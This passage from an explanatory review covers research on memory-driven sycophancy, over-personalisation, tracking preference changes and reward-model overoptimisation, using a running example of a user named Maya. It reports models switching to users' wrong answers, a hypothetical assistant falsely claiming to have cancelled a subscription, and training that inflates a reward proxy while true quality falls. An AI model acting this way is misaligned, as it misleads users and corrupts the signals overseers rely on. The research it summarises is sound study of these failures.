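For three of the models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Profiles seem to concentrate whatever makes a model agreeable, but the prompt that introduced the profile also told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. The Llama figures need particular caution because the researchers had to exclude 38% of the conversation histories after the model responded to them with gibberish.

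Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated synthetic conversations of the same length, agreement rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Real conversations raised Gemini's agreement by only about 3 points more than the synthetic ones did.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics. The students rated how closely the explanations matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Having the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had inferred the student's politics accurately. Between no understanding and a very accurate one, the rating rose by about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude. This is less clearly a fault,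 because every topic has several real policies to choose from, and a model can explain one that a student happens to like without getting anything wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address that ambiguity by counting only inappropriate agreement. They label each user claim in advance, for example as false, contested or impossible to verify, and record a failure when the model goes along with a claim that needs correcting. Their test set has 3,298 messages, each designed to draw agreement for a particular synthetic persona. They tested 14 models on these messages, varying the material that preceded them.

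A profile matching the persona, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The estimated increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. Personal conversations without a profile added 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they belonged to a different persona. A long run of mathematics, science and coding questions reduced agreement by 1.45 points. When that technical text came between the matching profile and the message, the total increase over no context fell to 2.42 points.

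The technical text lowered agreement here, whereas unrelated text raised it for some models in Jain and colleagues' study. The two papers used different filler, different tests and mostly different models, so both may be right about their own conditions. Together they don't support a general rule that a longer context makes a model more agreeable. They agree more about profiles, although the size of the effect varies greatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that their personas express preferences more clearly than real people do, which probably exaggerates the effect.

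The same paper examined human ratings as a possible source of sycophancy and reported only a weak preference for agreeable replies, often where agreement was appropriate.

### Memory systems against plain history

A memory system should improve on the simpler method of leaving the old conversation in the context. Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark, MIST, to compare the two. It uses 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree on the right choice. For each one, a language model invented a plausible misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer. Two models then simulated a conversation in which a user defended the misconception and an assistant gently corrected it.

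The researchers asked the original question afterwards with no context, with the whole conversation, or with what Mem0, MemOS or Zep had kept from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions for which a model gave the correct answer without context but switched to the user's wrong answer with it.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 6.1% of the time with the plain conversation, 17.1% with Zep, 34.6% with MemOS and 41.0% with Mem0. Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the plain conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 went from 16.2% to 69.8%. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller. GPT-5.2 rose from 1.5% to 4.3% with Mem0, and Qwen 3.5 had the largest increase, from 3.5% to 14.4%.

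In Bensal and colleagues' results, MiniMax 2.5 switched on 4.9% of science questions with MemOS and 5.7% with the plain conversation, although they describe the increase as present in every condition. Its rates with Mem0 and Zep were also within about 1.5 percentage points of its rate with the plain conversation.

To find the cause, the researchers swapped parts of the pipeline. The rate on moral questions was 31.2% when they introduced the extracted notes as memories and 21.4% when they introduced the full conversation the same way. They conclude that extraction is the main cause, and this comparison supports them. But the full conversation produced a rate of only 12.6% under a minimal prompt, so presenting text as memory also seems to make models defer to it.

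Sycophancy appears to depend more on what the notes keep than on how much they keep. When the researchers replaced the extracted notes with summaries of many different lengths, sycophancy did not rise steadily as the summaries got shorter. On moral questions, sycophancy with summaries averaged 57% of the rate with extracted notes.

Varying the conversations gave similar results. In one set the assistant always endorsed the user's misconception, and in another it firmly rejected it. With Zep, the firm assistant reduced later sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0 the rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, as if Mem0 had never stored the assistant's replies. But when the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. If Maya had written "oh, I didn't know spelt was wheat", the note would probably have been harmless.

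Memory can also preserve a user's correct belief. When the user was right and the model had initially been wrong, the model switched to the right answer on 86.7% of moral questions with Mem0 and 72.3% with the plain conversation. These rates rest on very few cases, since GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 moral questions wrong without context.

### Over-personalisation

An agent can use personal information badly even if it never agrees with a false claim. If Maya asks how vaccines work and the reply compares antibodies to dinner guests because she has people over on Fridays, the answer may be accurate but irritating. Hu and colleagues call this over-personalisation and divide it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy.

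OP-Bench, their benchmark, has 1,700 test items built from the long conversation histories of 20 speakers. Some questions are about topics the user has never discussed, and others are about topics that only resemble the user's interests. The repetition items test whether the model gives nearly the same answer to related but distinct questions. The sycophancy items test whether it accepts a false fact, takes the user's side in a dilemma, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist. The researchers tested six models, each without memory and with four kinds of memory.

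Every kind of memory lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1% relative to the same model without memory. With GPT-4o-mini, the score on unrelated questions fell from 99.9 out of 100 to 77.6 when the system simply retrieved passages from old conversations, and to 38.0 with MemU, which builds more elaborate notes. Part of the drop comes with having any memory at all, because a model without memory has nothing personal to insert and so scores almost perfectly on those questions.

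Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated systems tend to over-personalise more. Their overall scores support this, but the advantage of simple retrieval comes largely from the unrelated questions. On items containing a false factual claim, GPT-4o-mini scored 38.6 with simple retrieval and 44.4 with Mem0, compared with 81.0 without memory. The more sophisticated systems can also be much better at recall, their main purpose. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9% and simple retrieval 48.7%.

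### Repairing the memory or limiting its use

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0. The first added a warning that memories may record opinions or misconceptions. The second relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that the extractor would stop skipping them. The third replaced extraction with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation. They tested each version on MIST and on a long-conversation recall test.

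| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning added | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best on all three measures, though on moral questions they still produced about twice as much sycophancy as the plain conversation. They also cannot replace an old claim with a new one, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow. Relabelling the assistant's messages in order to include them is more an experimental method than a product feature. The extractor tends to record a misconception and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. In Maya's case, it would record that she thinks spelt is safe and also contains gluten.

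Another approach leaves stored memories unchanged and filters them after retrieval. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, built a gate that labels each retrieved memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user. It also classifies the question as calling for an objective or a personal answer. The system then uses a fixed table to determine whether to keep, drop or rewrite the memory. A rewritten belief includes a notice that the user holds it and that it is not an established fact.

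The researchers tested the gate on four small open models. On questions of objective fact, it reduced sycophancy in all four, and the reduction was statistically significant for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and automated judge. Dropping every memory reduced overall sycophancy more than the gate did, but it made answers that needed memory much worse. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 44.0% with the gate and 13.5% with no memories.

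The gate helped little when a memory conflicted with objective evidence, and three of the four models remained sycophantic at least 80% of the time. It also did not reliably beat the cruder method of labelling every memory and dropping none. Sharma and colleagues also adjusted the models' internal activations to discourage agreement, but this produced no statistically reliable further gain. Larger models may respond better to a label, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

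Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in five methods that filter or compress memories after retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, some improved the over-personalisation score by as much as 20.0% but lowered recall by up to 8.5%. Others left recall almost unchanged but improved the score by at most 6.7%. The summaries in Bensal and colleagues' experiment avoided this trade-off, perhaps because they changed what the system stored. Nobody has yet shown that the advantage lasts through months of use.

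Users could do some of the filtering themselves. Jain and colleagues propose that chatbots show users the memory profile and which details influenced a reply, and let them turn personalisation down. That would help Maya if she noticed an incorrect note reading "likes long answers", but it would help less with the note about spelt, which looks correct to her.

### Fitting the delivery and fitting the facts

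In the bandit example, the agent chose only the length of its answer, and the right length depended on the user. A real answer also makes claims. Maya's taste for brevity is a good reason to tell her about spelt in one sentence instead of five, but it doesn't affect whether spelt contains gluten. An agent can also fit its tone, order, vocabulary and examples to a person while giving everyone the same facts.

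Some facts about a person change the correct answer. Whether a loaf is safe for Maya's guest depends on his disease, so an assistant that ignored all personal information would get the question wrong. The labels Sharma and colleagues use are helpful here. A fact about the user can change which answer is true, and a preference can decide between good answers. A belief should do neither, but it can improve the explanation. Since Maya thinks ancient grains are safe, the assistant should mention that spelt is a kind of wheat, which it could skip for someone who already knew.

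A developer can test for the difference by asking the same question with Maya's belief in memory, with the opposite belief, and with neither. The three answers may be worded differently, but they should make the same claims about gluten. Jain and colleagues suggest a related check, in which a system compares its reply with one generated without context. This shows how context influences the reply, but not which reply is right. Even without context, GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the person asking in 73% of the dilemmas.

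An agent's delivery is harder to separate from its facts when the agent decides what to leave out. A warm, brief reply about spelt's nutty flavour could be true in every sentence and still endanger the guest by omitting a warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues account for this by counting omission as a form of agreement when they grade replies. An assistant that keeps its answers short because Maya dislikes long ones therefore needs to trim the recipe before the warning.

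A correctly labeled note may no longer be true. "Likes coffee" is a preference, so a gate should keep it when Maya plans her weekly shop, but the note is months out of date.

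## Noticing that a person's preferences have changed

Suppose an assistant correctly noted that Maya likes coffee. She accepted it in 100 weekly orders but has now begun taking it out of the basket. More data normally improves an estimate because all of it describes the same thing. In a non-stationary problem, one whose underlying rules change over time, old data can make the estimate worse. Maya's 100 acceptances are evidence of what she used to like, and the more of them the assistant has, the longer it can take to notice the change. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most metrics and modelling techniques for language models do not account for changing preferences.

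### How quickly to forget

The simplest estimate of Maya's taste is the share of orders in which she accepted coffee. After 100 acceptances and n refusals, this is 100/(100 + n), which falls below one half only at the 101st refusal. At one order a week, she would be offered unwanted coffee for almost two years. The estimate changes slowly because it gives old orders the same weight as recent ones.

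A common remedy is to move the estimate by a fixed fraction of its error each time:

$$Q_{t+1} = Q_t + \alpha\,(r_t - Q_t)$$

where Q is the estimate, r is 1 if Maya accepts the coffee and 0 if she refuses it, and α is the step size. After 100 acceptances Q is practically 1. With α = 0.1, each refusal multiplies it by 0.9, so it stands at 0.53 after six refusals and 0.48 after seven. An order loses a tenth of its weight with every order that follows, and one from a year ago counts for about 1/240 as much as the latest.

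The more weight an estimate gives to recent orders, the more it varies by chance. Suppose Maya's preferences haven't changed, and she accepts coffee in a random 90% of weeks and refuses it in the rest because her cupboard is full. Her average over 100 orders has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With a step size of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 7 points, and it doesn't shrink as the assistant records more orders. With a step size of 0.4, the assistant would detect a real change after two refusals, but the standard deviation would rise to about 15 points.

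### Expecting people to change

The assistant could instead calculate the probability that Maya still likes coffee. This requires assumptions about how often people refuse things they like and how often their tastes change. Suppose the probability is currently 0.99, and that Maya refuses coffee with probability 0.1 if she still likes it and 0.9 if she doesn't. If the assistant treats change as impossible, Bayes' rule gives this result after one refusal:

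$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.099}{0.108} \approx 0.92$$

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that her taste has switched, in either direction, since the last order. Before the refusal arrives, the probability that she likes coffee has already fallen to 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892. The refusal then takes it much lower:

$$\frac{0.892 \times 0.1}{0.892 \times 0.1 + 0.108 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.0892}{0.1864} \approx 0.48$$

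| Assumed chance of change per week | Probability she likes coffee after one refusal | After two refusals in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.09 |

Assuming that preferences can change also limits how certain the assistant can become. If it assumes they can't, each acceptance multiplies the odds that Maya likes coffee by 9. Starting from even odds, 100 acceptances produce odds of 9^100 to 1, and it then takes 101 refusals before the assistant judges her more likely to dislike coffee than like it, just as with the plain average. With a 10% chance of change each week, the probability that she likes coffee levels off at about 0.986.

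The drawback is that one stray refusal can now overturn a true belief. Maya refuses coffee one week in ten even while she likes it, or about five times a year, and each time the estimated probability that she likes it drops to 0.48. If she accepts coffee the following week, the probability recovers to 0.89. But if the assistant stops adding coffee once the probability falls below one half, she never gets the chance to accept it. Assuming a 1% chance of change is a reasonable compromise here, since a single refusal has little effect and a second is enough to change the assistant's belief.

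There is little evidence on how often everyday preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned and rated six preferences it might affect on a scale from 1 to 7. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again. Of the 470 experiences that had happened or were under way, 17.5% counted as changing preferences, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. That implies an average chance of roughly 6% or more that any one rating moved that far. Some of the movement between the two ratings may come from people using the scale inconsistently.

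A 10% chance that Maya's taste in drinks has changed is plausible in the fortnight when she starts a new job or her doctor warns her about caffeine. It is probably too high for an ordinary week, when nothing has happened that she would expect to affect her taste. An assistant could use a low chance by default and raise it when she mentions such an event, so that it would then be quicker to treat a refusal as a sign that her taste has changed.

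### Asking first and correcting afterwards

An agent can talk to the person instead of waiting for refusals to pile up. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, February 2026) describes PAHF, a method from Meta, Princeton and Duke in which the agent asks questions before acting and receives corrections afterward. PAHF keeps a separate memory for each user and doesn't change the model's weights. Each task goes through a loop of three steps.

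1. The agent looks up notes relevant to the request. If it still can't tell what the user wants, it asks.
2. It acts on the notes and on any answer it received.
3. The user reacts, and the agent uses a correction to update its notes.

Answers and corrections enter memory in the same way. A language model first checks whether the message contains personal information and discards the message if it doesn't. Otherwise, the model condenses the message into a short note, and the system finds the most similar note already in memory. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them into one note that replaces the old one; if not, the system adds the new note to memory. So when a user says "I've gone off coffee", the system should update the note "likes coffee" rather than keep both.

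Liang and colleagues prove two propositions about why an agent needs both kinds of feedback. They consider T tasks, during which the user's preferences switch at most K times. A task is ambiguous if the agent's best guess from everything it has seen would still be wrong with at least some fixed probability. The share of ambiguous tasks is γ.

The first proposition assumes that no task is ambiguous. If an agent never learns from corrections, its expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T, the number of tasks. An agent that updates after its first mistake following each of K preference switches makes at most K mistakes. The proof uses a case in which coffee is right up to a random point in the sequence and tea is right afterwards, and nothing the agent observes reveals the switch. At order t, coffee is wrong with probability t/T and tea with probability 1 − t/T. Without learning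 from corrections, the agent's best strategy is to serve coffee for the first half and tea for the second, which is wrong about T/4 times. Over 100 orders, that is about 25 mistakes, compared with one for an agent that learns from corrections.

The second proposition assumes that preferences never change but a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. An agent that never asks questions makes mistakes in proportion to γT. Suppose instead that it can ask k questions per ambiguous task, each with m possible answers. If each answer cuts the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of its previous value, then k questions cut it to at most m^−k.

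An agent that does both can expect this many mistakes compared with one that always knows the user's preferences:

$$O\left(K + \gamma T m^{-k}\right)$$

The O means "at most proportional to", and in this idealised setting the constant is 1. Suppose 20% of 1,000 orders are ambiguous, preferences change three times, and each question has four possible answers. With one question per ambiguous order, the bound is 3 + 200/4 = 53 mistakes. With two it is 3 + 200/16 = 15.5, and with three it is about 6. However, asking two questions on each of 200 orders means asking 400 questions, which the formula doesn't account for.

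### When a correction does not reveal the right action

The K in the bound depends on the strong assumption that the correction after a mistake identifies the right action. "Bring me tea instead" does identify it. If Maya only deletes the coffee, the assistant learns that coffee was wrong but not what to order instead. Suppose the shop sells 12 hot drinks, she now wants exactly one of them, and she deletes every wrong one. An assistant that tries the other 11 in random order makes six mistakes per change on average, including the coffee.

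Maya may also say nothing. If she corrects only one mistake in five, the assistant will have made five on average by the time she first corrects one. Her silence is especially harmful if the system counts an uncancelled order as approval, because each uncorrected mistake then strengthens the outdated note.

Corrections can be mistaken, too. Rewriting a note after a single complaint is like using a step size of 1, so one careless remark replaces a preference that Maya had confirmed for years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback. Such feedback may be common. In a deployment study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that after acting on a language model's answers, participants frequently revised their first ratings of those answers, especially for accuracy and relevance.

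The first proposition also overstates the need for corrections. It assumes that no order is ambiguous, so the agent never asks. But halfway through the sequence in the proof, an agent that allowed for a switch in preference would consider coffee and tea about equally likely. That order is ambiguous by the paper's own definition, so the agent could ask. Corrections are indispensable for an agent that asks only when its memory looks incomplete, but an agent that expects people to change can also ask because its memory is old.

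*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) addresses the related problem of deciding whether a message that contradicts memory reflects a genuine change. It proves that asking the user beats every rule that doesn't ask if the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is smaller than the error rate of the best guess. Suppose interrupting Maya is as bad as a 5% chance of a mistaken order, and she gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, for a total of 10%. The assistant should ask if the probability that she likes coffee is 0.48, because its best guess would be wrong 48% of the time, but not if the probability is 0.92, because the guess would be wrong only 8% of the time. With a 1% weekly chance of change and no new evidence, a probability of 0.99 takes 11 weeks to fall below 0.90, the point at which asking becomes worthwhile.

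People may be fairly tolerant of such questions. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries who had first rated language models' answers two years earlier. In a survey, participants viewed systems that learn from people's stated preferences or judgements more favourably than systems that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological profiles. The survey measured opinions about methods, though, and people may feel differently when a question delays their shopping.

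### Four phases with a change in the middle

Liang and colleagues tested their method in two simulated settings. In one, a robot in a home or office fetches and stores things for 40 users, who make requests such as "bring me my favourite drink". In the other, an agent shops for 20 users and buys one of three products or nothing. A product is acceptable only if every feature is acceptable, and many of the wrong products have just one unacceptable feature. In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both the agent and the users, but a fixed program judged the purchases.

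In the first phase, the agents started with empty memories and learned from feedback. In the second, the researchers tested them on new tasks without feedback. In the third, the researchers repeated the first phase's tasks but gave every user new preferences, so answers that had been right became wrong. In the fourth, they tested the agents again without feedback. They compared PAHF with an agent that could only ask questions, one that could only learn from corrections, and one with no memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly in the two test phases.

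| Test | No memory | Questions only | Corrections only | Both (PAHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, before the change | 32.3 ± 0.4 | 54.1 ± 1.1 | 67.9 ± 1.5 | 70.5 ± 1.7 |
| Robot, after the change | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 35.7 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 1.2 | 68.8 ± 1.3 |
| Shopping, before the change | 27.8 ± 0.2 | 34.4 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.3 ± 0.8 |
| Shopping, after the change | 27.0 ± 0.4 | 56.0 ± 0.7 | 66.9 ± 0.8 | 70.3 ± 1.1 |

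After the change in the robot setting, the last two agents scored 68.3% and 68.8%, so adding questions to corrections made no clear difference to their final scores. Questions helped mainly at the start, when they saved the agent from guessing. The prose of *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* gives the scores after the change as 67.9% and 70.5%, but this is almost certainly an error, because the paper's own table and its project page list those as the scores before the change.

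In the robot setting, the agent that could only ask questions scored 35.7% after the change, 9 points below an agent with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so requests no longer seemed ambiguous and it rarely asked about them, even though it was systematically wrong. In one example, it had asked a user called Avery about drinks and noted a preference for herbal tea. When Avery switched to coffee, the agent kept bringing herbal tea without asking. The same failure occurred when the researchers used GPT-4.1 as the agent (35.1%) or as the simulated user (30.4%).

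In the shopping setting, by contrast, the score of the agent that could only ask questions rose from 34.4% to 56.0% after the change, but it was still 11 to 14 points behind the two agents that used corrections. All three agents with memory improved by more than 20 points, perhaps because they had gone through a second round of learning. The tasks don't seem to have become easier to guess, because the agent without memory stayed at 27%. So the project page's conclusion that questions alone fail when preferences change holds clearly in only one of the two settings.

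The robot scores from before and after the preferences changed are also hard to compare. An agent without memory cannot learn anything about a user, yet its score rose by 12.5 points after the change. The new preferences must have been closer than the old ones to GPT-4o's default guesses. PAHF's lead over the agent without memory shrank from 38 points to 24.

The simulated users are very explicit when their preferences change. Avery tells one agent, "I changed my previous preference for herbal tea, but now I prefer coffee." This message gives the old preference and the new one and makes clear that Avery has switched, so it comes close to satisfying the assumption about corrections. The program that judges purchases gives less information. It identifies the unacceptable feature but not which of the remaining options the agent should choose.

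Kirk and colleagues directly tested simulated users of this kind. They had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants and repeat the experiment. The simulation reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the models, but on individual judgements it agreed with the participants much less than they agreed with themselves. Its conversations also developed differently from human ones. Liang and colleagues' comparison between kinds of feedback is therefore more trustworthy than their estimate of how quickly an agent would adapt to a particular person.

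### A lasting change or a sleepy morning

Alex, a simulated user in the robot setting, likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when he is drowsy. If he asks for tea one morning, "likes coffee" is still true but needs an exception. Liang and colleagues' prompts include a check for whether a preference has changed or only needs more detail. Phrases such as "now I prefer" count as signs of a change, whereas "I like X when tired" only adds information.

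People often say what they want without mentioning that they want it only in certain circumstances, such as when they are tired. Suppose Maya, before she went off coffee, sleeps badly and asks for tea. She may have switched to tea for good, or she may want tea only when she is sleepy. The request is equally likely under both explanations, so the assistant can't tell from it which is right. Using the earlier probabilities, on her next well-rested morning she has a 90% chance of accepting coffee if she wants tea only when sleepy, and a 10% chance if she has switched. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one accepted coffee makes the sleepy explanation 90% likely. The assistant can get that evidence only by offering coffee again. Alternatively, it can ask her when she requests tea whether she wants it just for today.

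Hossain and colleagues built a memory with separate layers for stable, contextual and transient preferences. The system's confidence in a note falls by a factor of exp(−γd) after d days without support, where γ is now a decay rate. γ is 0.01 for stable notes, 0.1 for contextual ones and 0.5 for transient ones, which gives half-lives of about 69 days, one week and 33 hours. After a week, a transient note such as "wants tea this morning" would have almost no influence, while a stable one such as "drinks coffee" would have lost only 7% of its strength. The researchers chose the three rates by trial on separate data. When they had the system learn the rates during training instead, the rates collapsed towards a single value, and the share of genuine preference changes that the system followed fell by 3.1 percentage points.

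Besides keeping or replacing a note, their system can narrow it to one situation, so that a request for brevity in morning meetings doesn't shorten a design review. It can also hold back a doubtful claim until something confirms it, and drop the claim after about two weeks if nothing does. If it is too uncertain which to do, it asks the user, and the researchers tuned it to ask at most once in every 12 interactions. Two weeks may suit an assistant that someone uses all day, but Maya shops weekly, so only about two orders could confirm her refusal before the system dropped it.

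The researchers tested this on simulated conversations that included abrupt, gradual and recurring changes, along with typos, sarcasm and weak hints that should have changed nothing. A simpler memory that favours recent statements followed 85.7% of the genuine changes but also accepted 41.2% of the false ones. The layered system followed 83.5% and accepted 8.9%. The test contained only 132 genuine changes, so the layered system missed about three more than the simpler memory did, while avoiding most of its false alarms. However, the layered system's training examples came from the same generator as the test, and the generated sarcasm may be easier to recognise than Maya's.

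### When nobody announces the change

PAHF's users state their new preferences. *HorizonBench* tests the harder case in which a person mentions only the event that changed their preferences. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but she doesn't tell the assistant about the new preference. The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. For each question, a model has to choose the reply that suits the user now from five options. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong options suits the old preference.

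All 25 models in the main comparison did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though the average gap in accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time on average, slightly more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Accuracy was low for both kinds of question, so most of the errors would have occurred even if nobody's preferences had changed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 52.8% overall, and ten models scored below the 20% that random guessing would give. Models could do worse than chance because the researchers had kept only questions that five models all answered wrongly without the history.

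In a smaller experiment with 200 of the questions, Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the conversations that expressed the old preference, described the life event, or showed later signs of the new preference. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full six months of conversations. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points. The models' errors here came from failing to infer the new preference from the event rather than from failing to find the right conversations.

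Searching memory doesn't solve this problem. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than picking at random. A conversation about a promotion shares few words with a request for advice or coffee. When an assistant hears about a promotion, it would have to consider what the promotion might change and mark the affected notes as doubtful.

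People can often infer the new preference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. However, they chose from five named preferences, which is easier than choosing from five replies after months of conversation. The inference is also uncertain in real life, since many chief executives, for example, enjoy a Socratic discussion. Asking the person may be the sensible response to the news, but the test doesn't include that option.

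Other tests give similar results. Li, Paranjape and colleagues report that models were also less accurate on changing preferences than on fixed ones in PersonaMem-v2, a 2025 benchmark. *AlpsBench* (2026) uses real conversations between people and language models, with expert-verified memories, and lists preference change among the things current models handle badly. *EvoArena* (2026) tests longer chains, in which a simulated user's preference changes up to five times. About 85% of the eligible preferences change, which makes it a demanding test of whether a memory keeps up. But an agent tuned on it might expect change too readily and drop Maya's coffee the first time the cupboard is full.

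People also have preferences about how often an assistant should ask. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn when a user wants them to ask, confirm, or go ahead. Each of four simulated users went through 99 sessions over four months, during which five events each changed one of these preferences. For example, a user may want to approve every message after seeing an agent send one too early. The users never stated these preferences and only reacted to what the agent did.

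In this test, agents with memory systems that retrieve notes did no better than agents with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files did better, but it applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong. Even when the correct preference was available, the agents often reverted to the model's default behavior. PAHF also retrieves short notes, but it adapted well, most likely because its users explained what they wanted. Maya might tolerate a question about coffee in March and by June answer every question with "whatever you think". To learn from that, the assistant would have to treat her answer as evidence of how she feels about being asked, as well as about coffee.

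## Why approval is an imperfect measure of what people need

An assistant that kept perfect track of Maya's tastes could still serve her badly, because it learns mostly from her approval, such as a rating, a thank-you, or an item she doesn't return. Her approval can fail to reflect her needs in at least four ways.

A polite user may thank an assistant even when it fails. When it can't find the cake tin she asked for, she writes, "Never mind, thanks so much for looking!" A system that judges success by the warmth of the message will record this failure as a success.

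A user may rate an agent's work too soon. After a long day, she might give five stars to a grocery basket full of ready meals, then lower that to two at the end of the month, when her budget is gone and half the meals are still in the freezer.

She may not see the outcome. She asks the assistant to cancel her coffee subscription, it reports that it has, and she thanks it. But the cancellation never reached the shop, and she will find out when the next bag arrives. The gluten is a harder case because she eats the bread and feels the effects, but doesn't know that the bread caused them.

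She may also enjoy being agreed with. If she says she will bake six individual soufflés for her guests, she may give five stars to an assistant that calls this a wonderful idea and three to one that tells her that her oven holds only four, even though the second response is more useful to her.

Collecting more ratings would not average these errors out, because they are not random. Politeness leads people to rate failures as successes but hardly ever the reverse, and a preference for agreement always favours replies that agree with the rater. Training on such ratings strengthens whatever behaviour the errors favour.

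### The overoptimisation curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens when developers train a language model against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, using up to 90,000 comparisons between pairs of replies. They then trained language models to score well on the smaller reward models and checked the results against the gold reward.

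The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where R is the gain over the starting model and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they erode. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen here only for illustration, the curve looks like this:

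| Distance d from the starting model | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 (the peak) |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0 |
| 35 | −2.3 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d = 0.7/0.3, so the curve peaks at about d = 10.3. The gain falls to zero when ln d = 1/0.3, at about d = 28. Beyond that point the model is worse than it was before training, although the reward model scores it higher than ever.

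Ordinary noise in the ratings can't make the gold reward fall. Suppose a rating is the sum of a reply's quality and luck, both normally distributed with the same spread. If a developer selects replies that score 2 points above average, their expected quality is 1 point above average. The rating exaggerates the gain, but higher-rated replies are still better on average. For the gold reward to fall, the reward model must make more systematic errors. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps.

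The usual remedy, a penalty on KL divergence, had much the same effect as stopping training earlier in these experiments. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Their experiment also leaves out the four problems with Maya's ratings. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curve shows only how an imitation of approval differs from approval itself. They name the gap between labels and what people intend as a second source of overoptimisation, which their setting doesn't capture. A perfect model of Maya's ratings would close the gap between imitation and approval, but it would still count her thanks for the missing cake tin as a success.

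### What later work changed

The same curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for the truth. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much.

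An imperfect measure does not always make replies improve and then get worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives that pattern for a broad class of methods that sample several replies and choose one by its score. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that their account also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by an improvement. Whether a measure's errors do harm depends on whether they favour the behaviour that training increases. A measure that scores every reply one point too high, for example, is harmless because it still ranks the replies correctly.

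Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but without a neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

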